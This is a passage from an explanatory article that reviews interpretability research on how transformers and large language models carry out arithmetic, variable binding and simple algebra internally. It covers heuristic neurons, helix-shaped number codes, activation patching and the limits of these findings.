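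These networks made at most about one mistake in a million sums. An earlier one-layer network reached only about 99% accuracy because it couldn't pass a carry along more than two digits. In a follow-up test, all seven two-layer addition networks learned the same algorithm, despite differences such as their random starting weights and the length of the numbers. However, they trained on an unlimited supply of sums, with extra examples of rare carries. They show what a transformer can learn, but a chatbot trained on ordinary text may learn something different.

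### Heuristics that vote on 226 − 68

Nikankin and colleagues found a much less orderly mechanism when they traced 226 − 68 through Llama3-8B. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the minus sign to the last position. From layer 16 onward, MLP neurons at that position raise the scores of possible answers.

The neuron for results between 150 and 180 is one of these. Others respond to a remainder, such as whether a number is even, or to a pattern of digits. Suppose three neurons each add 1 to the logit of every result that fits their rule:

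| Rule | 148 | 157 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Between 140 and 160 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The correct answer, 158, gets the highest score although no single neuron has calculated it. In the real model, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to reproduce most of its arithmetic. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one rule of this kind.

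To test whether the rules mattered, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell more on calculations that the rule covered than on others. The average drop was 29 points, from 95%, so the remaining rules often still produced the right answer. Accuracy fell much further when the researchers switched off neurons from several rules that covered the same calculation. In Pythia-6.9B, another open model, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. This happened at every stage of training they checked, so the rules don't seem to have replaced an earlier algorithm.

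The model's mistakes also fit this account. The calculations it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, so a shortage of rules didn't cause the errors. But together those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support, too little for the model to choose it. Someone following an algorithm would instead make a mistake at a particular step.

This is the strongest evidence for heuristics as an origin. Its main weakness is that the researchers compiled the list of rules by naming patterns they recognised in the neurons. A neuron that matches "ends in 8" could also be part of a more regular system.

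### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark argue for such a system. They studied addition in three open models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. Nikankin and colleagues also examined the first two.

They first gave GPT-J the numbers from 0 to 360 and looked at the residual stream after the first layer. Some of its patterns repeated every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, and for numbers below 100 another component rose steadily. They therefore described the code for a number a as:

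helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)]

The periods T₁ to T₄ are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and C is a fixed matrix that converts these nine values into a residual stream vector. Each cosine and sine pair is a Fourier feature that places the number on a circle. A point that moves around a circle while rising traces a helix, hence the name.

The model can then add by turning each circle, as in the Clock algorithm. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

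| Period | 36 | 59 | Total, less full turns | What it says about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | A multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95, if read precisely |

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last position. MLP blocks 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and blocks 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the answer.

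Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the model uses this code by replacing the real activation for the first number with the fitted helix. The real activation raised the correct answer's logit by 8.34, the helix by 7.21, and a general-purpose summary with as many components by 6.13. The helix therefore kept most of what the model needed for addition. For multiplying by 1.5, the helix raised the logit by less than the general-purpose summary did (5.16 against 6.65), so the model's code for numbers probably contains something more than the helix.

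The evidence supports an algorithm, but the researchers couldn't find the exact step that combines two helices into one, and the helix for the sum mattered less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models. They accept that a model may combine the Clock algorithm with other methods. GPT-J got only 80.5% of the sums right, so if it uses the Clock algorithm, it does so imprecisely.

### Rough size and last digit in Claude

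Lindsey and colleagues describe a different process for the same sum, 36 + 59, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with two paths. On the rough path, a feature for "add something near 57" leads to one for "something near 36 plus something near 60", and then to one for "the sum is near 92". The other path finds that the sum ends in 5.

An estimate of 92 and a last digit of 5 are enough to determine the sum, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The next closest, 85, is seven away. In this simplified picture, the method works whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. An estimate of 89 would lead to 85, which is off by ten.

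The rough path is a heuristic. The last-digit path relies on recall, but only of one entry in the addition table, 6 plus 9, which the model can use for sums it has never seen.

The memorised entry is also active in text that contains no written sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. If volume 1 came out in 1960, the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. The researchers replaced the features for "6 plus 9" with those for "9 plus 9", and the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the model calculated the year and had not just memorised the citation.

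Claude can also use a result without writing it. For (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 push toward the answer 9. Other features respond to the multiplication still to come, and the model uses the 9 to reach 27. A loan calculation needs many such hidden steps, such as adding 1 to 0.005 before raising the result to a power. Like the cosine cases, though, these examples are hand-picked.

### Six months after August

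The fullest account of a single calculation comes from Feucht and colleagues, who asked Llama-3.1-8B which month is six months after August. A loan question can require the same step if the bank pays out the money in August and the first payment is due six months later.

To find the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. Earlier research had found that the model represents the months as points on a circle, which suggested that it would use the Clock algorithm with a period of 12, moving halfway round the circle from August to February.

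Probes found the month circle at the starting month's token in every layer. At the last position, where the model combines the month with the six, they couldn't reliably find it until layers 22 to 25. The addition happens earlier, in layer 18. This was an early clue that the model is very unlikely to add by rotating the circle.

What the probes did find in layer 18 were circles with periods suited to ordinary decimal numbers, mainly 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an account by the research company where part of the team works, explains that the model solves a separate small sum on each circle. For 6 + 8, the first four are:

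| Period | Code of 6 | Code of 8 | Code of the sum | Other sums up to 30 with this code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | All other even numbers |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4, 9, 19, 24, 29 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 4, 24 |
| 20 | 6 | 8 | 14 | None |

Each code is the remainder after dividing a number by the period. On the circle of period 10, for instance, the code for 6 + 8 = 14 is 4. Only 14 fits all four codes.

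The circle of period 100 could in theory identify every sum here by itself. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, so a small error could turn 14 into 13 or 15. On the circle of period 2, 14 is directly opposite both of them. Goodfire thinks the small circles serve to separate neighbours in this way, but calls the question open.

**Patching between months and sums.** The earlier experiment that copied the internal state of "6+8=" into month questions showed that the model can turn 14 into February. Similar patches worked for weekdays and hours, and the success rate was at least 40% for all three kinds of question. The reverse patch is stronger evidence of how the model answers an ordinary month question. When Feucht and colleagues copied the state from "six months after August" into an unrelated addition, the model tended to write 14, and the patch never made the name of a month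 more likely.

This test can also distinguish sums that lead to the same month. Sums of 3 and 15 both mean March, and a model that added on a circle of twelve would represent them the same way. After patching, Llama gave different numbers for them, so at this stage it still had the full sum and had not yet reduced it to a month.

Sometimes the patched model wrote 114 instead of 14. The two numbers have the same code on every circle whose period divides 100, including all six listed above. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never has to represent hundreds when it works with months, since the sums are always small.

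Llama answered 82% of the month questions correctly when the number to add was 12 or less. Most of its errors came when the answer passed the end of the year. The researchers also asked about longer periods, such as twenty months after October. The sum is 10 + 20 = 30, and subtracting 24 leaves 6, which is June. When the model gave a wrong month, patching its state into an addition produced the correct sum in 63% of interventions, which suggests that it had often added correctly before giving the wrong month.

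In these cases, the model calculated correctly but failed to convert the result. Someone who saw only the wrong month might conclude that the model had guessed. A wrong loan payment could likewise hide a correct intermediate result.

The study doesn't explain how Llama converts 14 to February. It found that Llama can't do explicit modular arithmetic with 12, such as finding the remainder when 14 is divided by 12, so Llama probably has no general procedure for this step. Llama could have memorised that 14 goes with February and 15 with March, but the researchers didn't test that.

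Feucht and colleagues looked for the neurons that do the addition by searching layer 18 for those that write to the directions carrying the answer. They found 28 for ordinary sums. These included all 16 of the neurons they found for months, all 15 for weekdays, and 25 of the 26 for hours, so the model seems to use one adding mechanism for all four tasks.

The neurons fall into groups by period. Within a group, each neuron contributes an arrow on its circle, and the arrows add up to one pointing at the code of the sum. Two neurons handle the circle of period 2. When the researchers switched off only those two, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours, as expected if this circle separates odd from even.

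Each of these neurons multiplies two readings of the residual stream. In about 17 of the 28, one reading depends on the starting month, day or hour and the other on the number to add. The Clock algorithm's trigonometric identities use such products, so the neurons may carry out part of the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate. For ordinary sums, however, both readings in all 28 neurons depend on both numbers, which makes the mechanism harder to interpret.

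The researchers also changed the codes directly. For four months after March, the sum is 7 and the answer is July. Setting the circles to 6 should change the answer to June, and such changes generally produced the predicted answer, but the researchers had to make the circles about ten times larger than normal. Goodfire acknowledges that this leaves the account incomplete, since a change of that size may affect the network in ways that its normal activity does not.

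Together, the patches make it unlikely that the model recalls the whole answer and support the idea that it uses an algorithm to add, at least for small sums. The findings cover one model and only questions that count forward, so they may not apply to other models or to questions that count backward, such as "four months before July".

### How far the accounts agree

Some of the disagreement comes from describing the same neurons at different levels. Nikankin and colleagues would call a neuron that promotes every result ending in 4 a heuristic, while Feucht and colleagues would treat it as part of the period-10 circle. Such neurons look like a collection of rules when examined one at a time, but form a circle when examined as a group. Claude's features for a sum's last digit could likewise reflect the period-10 circle, and its rough estimate could reflect a larger one.

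But the circles don't account for everything. A neuron on a circle of period 100 that fires for results between 150 and 180 should also fire for results between 50 and 80 and between 250 and 280. If it fires in only one of these ranges, it follows a separate rule. Nikankin and colleagues similarly call Fourier features a partial view of a more complex mechanism.

The accounts conflict more sharply over the last-digit step in addition. Lindsey and colleagues describe a memorised table, in which training has to supply an entry for each pair of digits, whereas the Clock algorithm needs one rule for all pairs. The two accounts predict different errors. A faulty table entry for 6 and 9 would spoil 36 + 59 and 16 + 29 but not 36 + 58, while an imprecise rotation would cause mix-ups between neighbouring results for many pairs. Nobody has traced Claude and Llama with the same method on the same sums,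 so the two models may also just work differently.

The range of problems matters too. Kantamneni and Tegmark used additions of numbers below 100, which Llama3.1-8B got right 98% of the time. Nikankin and colleagues used all four operations and numbers up to about 1,000. A model could add small numbers with something close to an algorithm and rely on looser rules for larger numbers and other operations. The month study gives some support for this. When only the 28 neurons were left active in their layer's MLP block, most new errors came from sums of two large numbers.

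### The same neurons in symbols, words and code

Users rarely ask for a bare sum. The loan question is a word problem, the formula is in symbols, and ChatGPT may write the calculation as code. If a model used a separate mechanism for each format, we could learn little about the others by testing one.

The format of a problem affects how accurately a model solves it. Naganna and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B the same multiplications in three forms, and it got 96.9% right as Python code, 75.4% as bare arithmetic and 65.3% as word problems. Copying activations from a successful run into the neurons shared by all three forms repaired 80% to 85% of the failed multiplications, so in most failures the model had the right neurons but the prompt had put them in the wrong state.

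The sharing was strongest among the 50 to 100 most important neurons in each layer. Only 30.6% of the shared neurons matched exactly the same types of rule in all three formats. The figure ranged from 53.9% for addition to 20.1% for multiplication. An exact match is a strict requirement because one neuron can match several types, and the lists of types still overlapped far more than chance would predict. The neurons seem to do related but not always identical work in each format.

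Language models can be much less accurate at arithmetic when the numbers are written as words. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 13 open models on sums such as "44 + 22 =" and "forty-four plus twenty-two equals". The median accuracy was 87.4% with digits, 36.4% with English words, 17.9% with Spanish words and 6.8% with Italian words.

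They then found the 1% of MLP units that mattered most for each format and measured the overlap, which is the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either. For digits and English it averaged 0.145, which means that about a quarter of each set was shared, compared with 1% for two random sets. The overlap was smaller for Spanish and Italian, where the models also did worse.

Models with more overlap were generally better at sums in English words. A model almost always got a sum in words wrong when it hardly used its digit units, and was more likely to get it right, though not always, when it did use them. de Varda and colleagues don't know what procedure the units carry out, so they can't tell whether a correct answer came from heuristics or an algorithm. Their result is consistent with Naganna and colleagues' claim that the models do better when a new format activates the existing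 arithmetic units.

The circuit a model uses seems to depend more on what it has to do with the numbers than on how they are written. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared circuits in five open models. The models used similar circuits to calculate 2 × 1 + 3 whether it was written in digits or in words, but a different circuit to spell out the expression without calculating it. By analogy, a model could write (1 + 0.005)^360 correctly in the loan formula and still lack the circuit to evaluate it.

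### Why memorisation and arithmetic share weights

Merullo and colleagues found that removing weights linked to recitation in OLMo-2 7B also damaged arithmetic. Knowing how they chose those weights helps in interpreting the result.

Researchers measured how quickly a model's errors grow as its weights change in a given direction, averaged over about 20 million tokens of text. A direction that many kinds of text depend on gets a high score, while one that matters only for a single memorised passage gets a low score because changing the weights along it leaves errors on nearly all other text unchanged. The researchers removed low-scoring directions from the MLP weights in three late layers.

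The edit specifically damaged calculation. On a set of difficult exam questions, the mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while the computer science score stayed at about 26%. Before the edit, simple additions and subtractions activated the low-scoring directions more strongly than ordinary text did.

A low score means only that the model relies on a direction for few texts. The rule for results between 150 and 180 would probably score low, although it is not a stored answer. A true algorithm for addition might also score low, because most text contains no sums. The result is therefore consistent with recall, heuristics or an algorithm.

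The study's results on facts suggest a way to narrow this down. After the edit, accuracy mostly held up on common kinds of facts, such as a country's largest city, but fell by as much as 78% on the rarest kinds, such as a company's chief executive. If the model had memorised sums in the same way, the edit should reduce accuracy less on common sums such as 25 + 25 than on rare ones such as 67 + 28. If it calculated both with the same weights, accuracy should fall about equally on both.

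### How a small network multiplies

Bai and colleagues also looked inside the small network that learned to multiply four-digit numbers, and inside one that failed to learn, to see how each handled the middle digits.

In 4,127 × 3,658 = 15,096,566, the hundreds digit comes from adding three products, 1 × 8, 2 × 5 and 7 × 6, to a carry of 5 from the tens. The total is 65, so the digit is 5.

The successful network has only two layers. In the first, each attention head picks out a pair of digits, and the network stores information about that pair at an earlier token position. When the network writes the hundreds digit, heads in the second layer read the relevant pairs from those positions. In this example, the network stores the pair (1, 8) at one position, the pairs (2, 5) and (7, 6) at another, and the pairs needed for the carry at a third.

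Each stored vector is a weighted sum of the codes for two digits. Those codes again use Fourier features, with periods of 2, 5 and 10. In a three-dimensional plot, the even digits form one pentagon and the odd digits form a second, parallel one. The failed network had no such pattern.

Probes supported the same conclusion. A probe could read the running total for a column, such as the 65 above, much more accurately in the successful network than in the failed one. In the successful network, changing a digit in the question also affected the middle digits of the answer that depend on it, while some of these effects were missing in the failed network.

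The researchers then trained a new network without written steps but with the extra task of predicting the running total for each column, and it learned to multiply perfectly. This is better evidence than the probes alone because it shows that supplying the missing quantity during training fixes the problem.

The evidence from the successful network suggests that it computes its answers with an algorithm, while the failed network's errors in the middle digits are consistent with heuristics. Both networks read and wrote numbers from the last digit to the first, which makes carrying easier than it is for ChatGPT. These results also don't explain how a large model such as Qwen3.5-397B gets more than 99% of four-digit products right without writing out the steps.

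*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication involves distant connections only because the two numbers are written in a single line. If the digit products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters can learn it.

The two papers are compatible on the main facts. Bai and colleagues describe what a transformer must do when it reads numbers in a line, and the later paper explains why that layout makes the task hard. A language model always reads numbers in a line because its input is a sequence of tokens. According to the later paper, writing out the working only partly helps, since it is also a line of text.

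## What has been found inside models that handle symbols

The arithmetic studies start with the numbers already in place. To use the loan formula, ChatGPT also has to keep track of what r stands for, replace each r with 0.005, and sometimes rearrange the formula, for example to find how much someone can borrow for a payment of 1,000 a month. Researchers know much less about these steps than about arithmetic, and most of the detailed findings come from small transformers trained on a single task.

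### Linking a letter to its value

Consider these two lines:

```
r = 0.005
1 + r =
```

Variable binding means linking a letter to its value so that later steps can use it. An ordinary computer program stores the value in memory and uses the letter as its address. A transformer has no such memory built in, so it has to learn a substitute during training.

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer on short programs in which each line set a letter equal to a digit or to another letter. A shortened program might contain b = 8, q = b and z = q, and end with a query for z. To answer 8, the model has to follow the chain back through q and b and ignore lines about other letters. After training, it answered more than 99.9% of new programs correctly.

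The researchers traced the 8 with activation patching, using activations from a run of the same program with a different starting digit. The digit moved from the first line to the b on the right side of the second line, then to the q on the right side of the third, and finally to the question. A few attention heads carried out each move.

The model also kept a shortcut it had learned before the general method. Early in training, it reached 56% accuracy mainly by giving the digit from the first or second line, which was often right because long chains tended to start there. In the finished model, when the answer was on the first line, the model usually still moved the digit directly to the question instead of passing it along the chain. One network can therefore contain both an algorithm and a heuristic, and the layout of the problem can determine which one produces the answer. Someone testing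 whether a model substitutes values correctly should vary the order in which the question gives them.

There is some evidence of binding in larger language models too. Wu and colleagues cite studies that found internal vectors linking entities to their attributes. In *Attention as Binding*, Dhayalkar (2026) describes attention as matching a role, such as "monthly rate", to the value that fills it, and argues that a model confuses variables when its codes for different roles interfere with each other. This theory would explain a reply that uses the yearly rate in place of the monthly one, but the paper reports no experiments.

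### Joining the lookup to the sum

To complete 1 + r, a model has to look up the value of r and add it to 1. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to do both steps. A typical question is `c=1, b=17, b+19`, and the answer is 36. The sums are modular, starting again from zero at 59. Each number is one token, each layer has one attention head, and only the second layer has an MLP block.

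The finished model answers in three steps:

1. In the first layer, the 17 attends to the letter just before it, so its position now also holds a code for b. The equals sign at the end attends to the two items to be added, b and 19.
2. In the second layer, the equals sign attends to the 17, because both positions now hold the code for b. It also attends to the 19.
3. The MLP block receives the codes for 17 and 19 added together and produces 36, using Fourier features.

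The lookup is a variant of the induction head. The adding step is the same whether the question contains b + 19 or 17 + 19, and the vectors entering the MLP block were nearly identical in both cases. When the researchers ran the adding step by itself, feeding it the codes for two numbers directly, it got 99.94% of the 3,481 possible pairs right, missing about two.

To rule out recall, Exoo and colleagues removed about 30% of the number pairs from training in every form. If 1 + 3 was missing, so was c=1, c+3. The model still got 99.4% of the missing sums right. It also got 99.6% right when a letter appeared in a position it never had in training. This is strong evidence that the model uses an algorithm, although it needed to see at least a quarter of all pairs before it could handle the rest.

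The model first learned to add plain numbers. Thousands of training steps later, its accuracy on sums with letters rose sharply as the lookup formed. It could then pass the looked-up number to the adding mechanism it already had.

*Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in a model that adds the values of three variables. Attention in the first layer finds the variables' names, attention in the second fetches their values, and the last MLP block adds them.

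In a loan question, unlike in these exercises, the model also has to match each number to a letter in the formula and convert the rate. The converted rate, 0.005, takes three tokens, so the model can't write it after a single lookup.

### Letters with no fixed meaning

In *Assign and Add*, 17 means the same thing in every question, so a model can learn a fixed representation of it. But in algebra, r can be an interest rate in one problem and a radius in the next. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) studied an extreme case of this in *In-Context Algebra*. They trained a four-layer transformer on sequences of 200 facts such as "kc = f", which means that combining k with c gives f. Each sequence gave the 16 available letters new meanings, so the model could not learn a fixed meaning for any of them.

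The facts came from groups, which are sets with a rule for combining any two elements. One element, the identity, leaves every other unchanged, as 0 does in addition. Each element has an inverse that cancels it, and regrouping a longer combination doesn't change the result. For example, the hours on a clock form a group under addition. The training groups included clocks with 3 to 10 hours, and the rotations and reflections of a triangle, a square and a pentagon. The order in which rotations and reflections are combined can change the result.

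Here is a short sequence based on one in the paper:

> pf = p, ee = n, ae = f, pp = e, pn = f

These facts fit a five-hour clock on which f is 0, p is 1, e is 2, a is 3 and n is 4. The model receives only the letters, but it can apply rules to them to answer new questions.

| Question | Rule | Working | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| np | Copy the reversed fact | pn = f | f |
| af | Identity | pf = p shows that f changes nothing | a |
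| pe | Elimination | Every letter except a is impossible | a |
| an | Associativity (regrouping) | n = ee, so an = a(ee) = (ae)e = fe = e | e |

One attention head does most of the copying. If the same question appeared before, the head attends to the earlier answer and raises that letter's logit. Patching this head into sequences with nothing to copy raised the probability of the copied answer by 0.91 on average, while no other head had an effect above 0.08.

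If only the reversed fact is available, the same head copies the answer from it. This heuristic is reliable only when order doesn't matter. On clocks, where it doesn't, the head's top choice was right 97% of the time. For rotations and reflections, where order can matter, it was right only 32.5% of the time, because the head still copied the letter it attended to. When the researchers inserted a false version of a fact next to the true one, the head promoted both answers.

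With 200 facts, the model could answer about 90% of the questions by copying, so high overall accuracy is weak evidence that it does algebra. Todd and colleagues therefore also tested it on questions for which neither the fact nor its reverse had appeared. Given enough facts, it still answered almost all of these correctly.

**The identity rule.** For af, one head promotes both letters. The copying head then lowers the logit of f, because an earlier fact shows that f is the identity, and this leaves a. The researchers tested this on questions whose correct answer was neither letter. When they pushed the model's internal state toward the pattern for identity questions, the model answered with one of the two letters 99.2% of the time. Adding a false fact that made one letter look like the identity usually made the model answer with the other, in 96% of cases when the false identity was the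 first letter and in 80% when it was the second.

**Elimination.** In a group, combining p with different elements always gives different results. The facts pf = p, pp = e and pn = f therefore rule out p, e and f as the answer to pe. Combining different elements with e in second place also gives different results, so ee = n and ae = f rule out n and, again, f. Of the group's five letters, only a remains, so pe = a.

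The model represents both the possible letters and the excluded ones, and interventions show that it uses both sets. Todd and colleagues found 16 directions in the last attention layer's output that represent the possible letters. When they swapped the output along these directions between two sequences, the answer changed as predicted in 99.8% of cases. A similar experiment located the representation of the excluded letters.

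The model did much worse on questions that required associativity, the rule that allows regrouping. With 50 facts in the sequence, it got 60.2% of these questions right, compared with 97% to 100% for the other rules. With 200 facts, it got 40% right. This matters for formulas because rearranging one often involves regrouping its terms.

The researchers didn't trace how the model answers the regrouping questions it gets right. When copying was impossible, the identity rule and elimination were enough to answer about 68% of questions, averaged over sequences of different lengths, but the model got about 87% right. Something else, perhaps partial use of associativity, therefore accounts for at least 19 percentage points of its success.

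The model also did almost perfectly on three eight-element groups that were absent from training, so it had not just memorised the training groups. Its performance on less structured systems depended on which rules still held. It did well on semigroups, which keep associativity but may have no identity. On quasigroups, where elimination works but associativity may not hold, it never got above 50% when it couldn't copy. But it reached 100% with about 50 facts on the questions that elimination could settle.

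Accuracy fell to almost zero on magmas, which can have any table of results. A missing entry in such a table doesn't follow from the others, so no method could reliably find it. We can therefore infer little from the drop about the model's ability to reason.

The researchers didn't find the circular number codes that other models use for arithmetic. They attribute this to the task, since a letter whose meaning changes in every sequence can't have a permanent position on a circle. A model that adds numbers on circles may therefore handle the letters of a formula differently.

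Regrouping can also cause errors in a model trained on ordinary text. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) tested phi-1.5, a small language model, on logical expressions such as "not not True". Rewriting this as "not (not True)" doesn't change its value, but adding such brackets cut the model's performance by 40%. The model also used different circuits for the two forms. A model that treats equivalent formulas this differently could handle the loan formula correctly in its textbook form but fail on a rearranged version.

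### Choosing the operation before calculating

Before a model can write a formula for a word problem, it has to choose the operations. In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this choice separately from calculation, using Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models trained to follow instructions. In one problem, someone earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. The models had to give the answer, 10, in one version and only the expression, 12 × (50/60), in another. A third version replaced the numbers with letters, so the answer was x × (y/60).

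Without written working, the models made fewer errors writing the expression than evaluating it. Across four models, written working raised accuracy by an average of 59 percentage points on evaluating expressions, but by only 7 on writing formulas in letters. Without working, Llama-3 8B still got only 45.7% of the formulas in letters right, and Qwen2.5-32B got 76.8%. Even so, a wrong numerical answer is weak evidence that a model chose the wrong formula.

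Cheng and colleagues then looked inside Llama-3 8B as it solved simple problems in a single forward pass. At the last token of the question, information about the operation arrived in layers 13 and 14, and the numbers arrived in layers 15 and 16. The calculation began in layer 18. Feucht and colleagues also found addition in layer 18 of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, using questions about months.

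Patching confirmed the order. The researchers copied the model's state from a problem that required 5 + 3 into one that required 11 − 7. Copying the state at layer 14 made the model more likely to answer 18, which is 11 + 7, because the patch carried over the addition but not the numbers. Copying it at layer 18 made the model answer 8, because the patch now carried the whole calculation.

They also copied the state from a problem in letters, whose answer was x − y, into the problem that required 5 + 3. The model shifted toward answering 2, which is 5 − 3. The copied state came from the point where the model was about to write the "x", and its middle layers already held the subtraction. This suggests that a language model can select the operation in a formula before writing the first symbol. It also shows that letters and numbers can share an internal code for an operation.

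These problems had only one or two operations, while the loan formula has several and uses the same power twice. The method also examines one token position at a time, so it can't show how a model keeps a longer formula consistent while writing it.

In an earlier study of plans for longer solutions, *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 on artificial school problems. Suppose X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and the task is to find Y. The shortest solution calculates X and then Y, and leaves out E. The model nearly always wrote the shortest solution, even for problems that needed more steps than any in its training. There were billions of possible solution templates, so it could not have memorised them all.

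By the end of the question, a probe on the model's last layer could identify which quantities the solution would need, more accurately than a probe on an untrained copy of the network. The model had also computed which quantities depended on which, including some that the solution didn't need.

The model's mistakes suggest that it also used this information. In more than half the cases where the model calculated an unnecessary quantity, the probe had already marked that quantity as needed. So an error can begin before the model writes the first line of its solution. In a loan calculation, for example, a model might include an irrelevant fee because it had already marked the fee as needed, even though each line of its working is correct.

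The experiment is now old, and the model knew nothing except these problems. In larger models, the same kind of planning remains a hypothesis.

### Transformers trained to do algebra

Some transformers have learned to do symbolic mathematics directly. *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (Shafiq, England and Zaidi, 2026) dates this work to 2020, when Guillaume Lample and François Charton trained transformers to find indefinite integrals. To integrate 2x·cos(x²), for example, the model has to write sin(x²), whose derivative is 2x·cos(x²).

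Lample and Charton used existing algebra software to make the training examples. Differentiating sin(x²), for instance, gives an integration problem whose answer is already known. The transformer processed each problem and its solution as two sequences of symbols, much as a translation program processes sentences in two languages. It reached high accuracy and solved some problems that conventional software couldn't finish within the time limit.

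Those scores may overstate what the model could do. Shafiq and colleagues report that a later analysis found up to 74% of the test expressions differed from a training expression only in a constant or a sign. A model trained on x·cos(x²) + 2 could correctly answer a test question about x·cos(x²) + 5 by recalling the pattern and changing one term. Accuracy also fell when the test problems came from a different generator. The model may still have learned general rules of integration, but the original test couldn't distinguish using them from recall.

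Researchers know little about how such models work inside. The survey found only one paper on symbolic integration that used a tool for explaining a network's decisions. The transformers in that paper chose which integration methods to try rather than writing the integral themselves. The tool measured how much each symbol in the problem affected the choice. Most of the results explained little, but one function counted strongly against a particular method, and the researchers confirmed that the method could not handle that function.

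Other systems use a network only to choose the next step and leave the algebra to ordinary software. One system in the survey solves linear equations this way. A bad choice may not lead to a solution, but it can't make the algebra wrong. Solving linear equations is close to rearranging a formula, but here the software does the rearranging, and according to the survey, the network's choices remain unexplained.

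van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, looked for circuits in a transformer that writes formulas. The model, NeSymReS, receives data points and writes an equation that fits them. For each of several symbols, such as sin, log and +, the researchers searched for a set of attention heads and MLP blocks that was enough to produce it.

One circuit for sin had 57 components. When only these were active in the part of the network that reads the data, sin was always among the model's three most likely symbols. It never was when these components alone were replaced by their average activations. This shows that the circuit matters, but not how it recognises a sine wave in the data.

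Of the 28 circuits the researchers found, 13 passed all the tests for being sufficient, necessary and free of unneeded components. The circuits used 40% to 78% of the components, so they narrow the search only a little. Probes helped even less, because they usually worked about as well on components outside a circuit as on those inside it.

### The missing study of rearrangement

No published study seems to have traced the internal activity of a pretrained chat model while it rearranges or derives a formula with several terms. Some papers have titles that suggest such work but study something else. *Interpretability Framework for LLMs in Undergraduate Calculus* (2025), for example, analyses the steps that models write and how changes to the question affect them, but not the models' activations.

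The nearest evidence is from Cheng and colleagues, who showed that Llama-3 8B settles on an operation before it writes a simple expression. Rearranging requires more. In the smaller loan question, the first payment is M = P·r + 250, where P is the debt. To find P, a model has to reverse both operations and also their order, subtracting 250 first and then dividing by r:

P = (M − 250) / r

With a payment of 650 and a rate of 0.005, this gives a debt of 80,000. A model could write the same rearranged formula either by applying the two steps or by recalling a common pattern for equations of this shape.

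Existing methods could help separate them. A researcher could take the model's state just before it writes the right-hand side and replace it with the state from M = P·r − 250, whose solution has a plus sign. If the model then wrote P = (M + 250) / r, the patched state would contain information about the reversed operation before the model wrote it. To test whether the model also works out the order of the steps, the researcher could patch from M = (P + 250)·r, where the division must come first.

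## How much of ChatGPT these findings explain

Studying how a model rearranges M = P·r + 250 would require access to its weights, and the result would describe only that model. ChatGPT is far more capable than most of the models in the studies above, and OpenAI trained it to reason in writing, which can take thousands of tokens. Even in the open models, researchers have explained only part of what happens, and more than one explanation may fit the same behaviour.

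### One-token answers and successful prompts

Most studies of arithmetic inside language models examine only one output token. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026), for example, follows earlier work in using only sums whose numbers and results each fit into one token. The loan payment takes five tokens, so a tester would have to repeat the analysis for each one, for instance by giving the model "1," and tracing what makes it write "199".

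A model may also use a different method for longer answers. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes networks trained from scratch on addition. When answers spanned several tokens, the networks had to produce remainders. In 12,647 + 5,589 = 18,236, for example, the last token is 236, the remainder when 647 + 589 = 1,236 is divided by 1,000. These networks learned circular codes for numbers. When every answer was a single token, several methods worked, and the codes varied with the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. Long answers might therefore push a model toward an algorithm more strongly than the short ones that researchers usually study.

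Researchers also tend to keep only the prompts that the model gets right, because a failed prompt may not use the mechanism they are looking for. On multiplication word problems, a circuit found this way in Llama-3-8B describes only about two-thirds of the model's attempts. However, the failures that Nikankin et al. and Naganna et al. examined seem to come mostly from the usual neurons being in the wrong state rather than from a separate process.

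### What attribution graphs leave out

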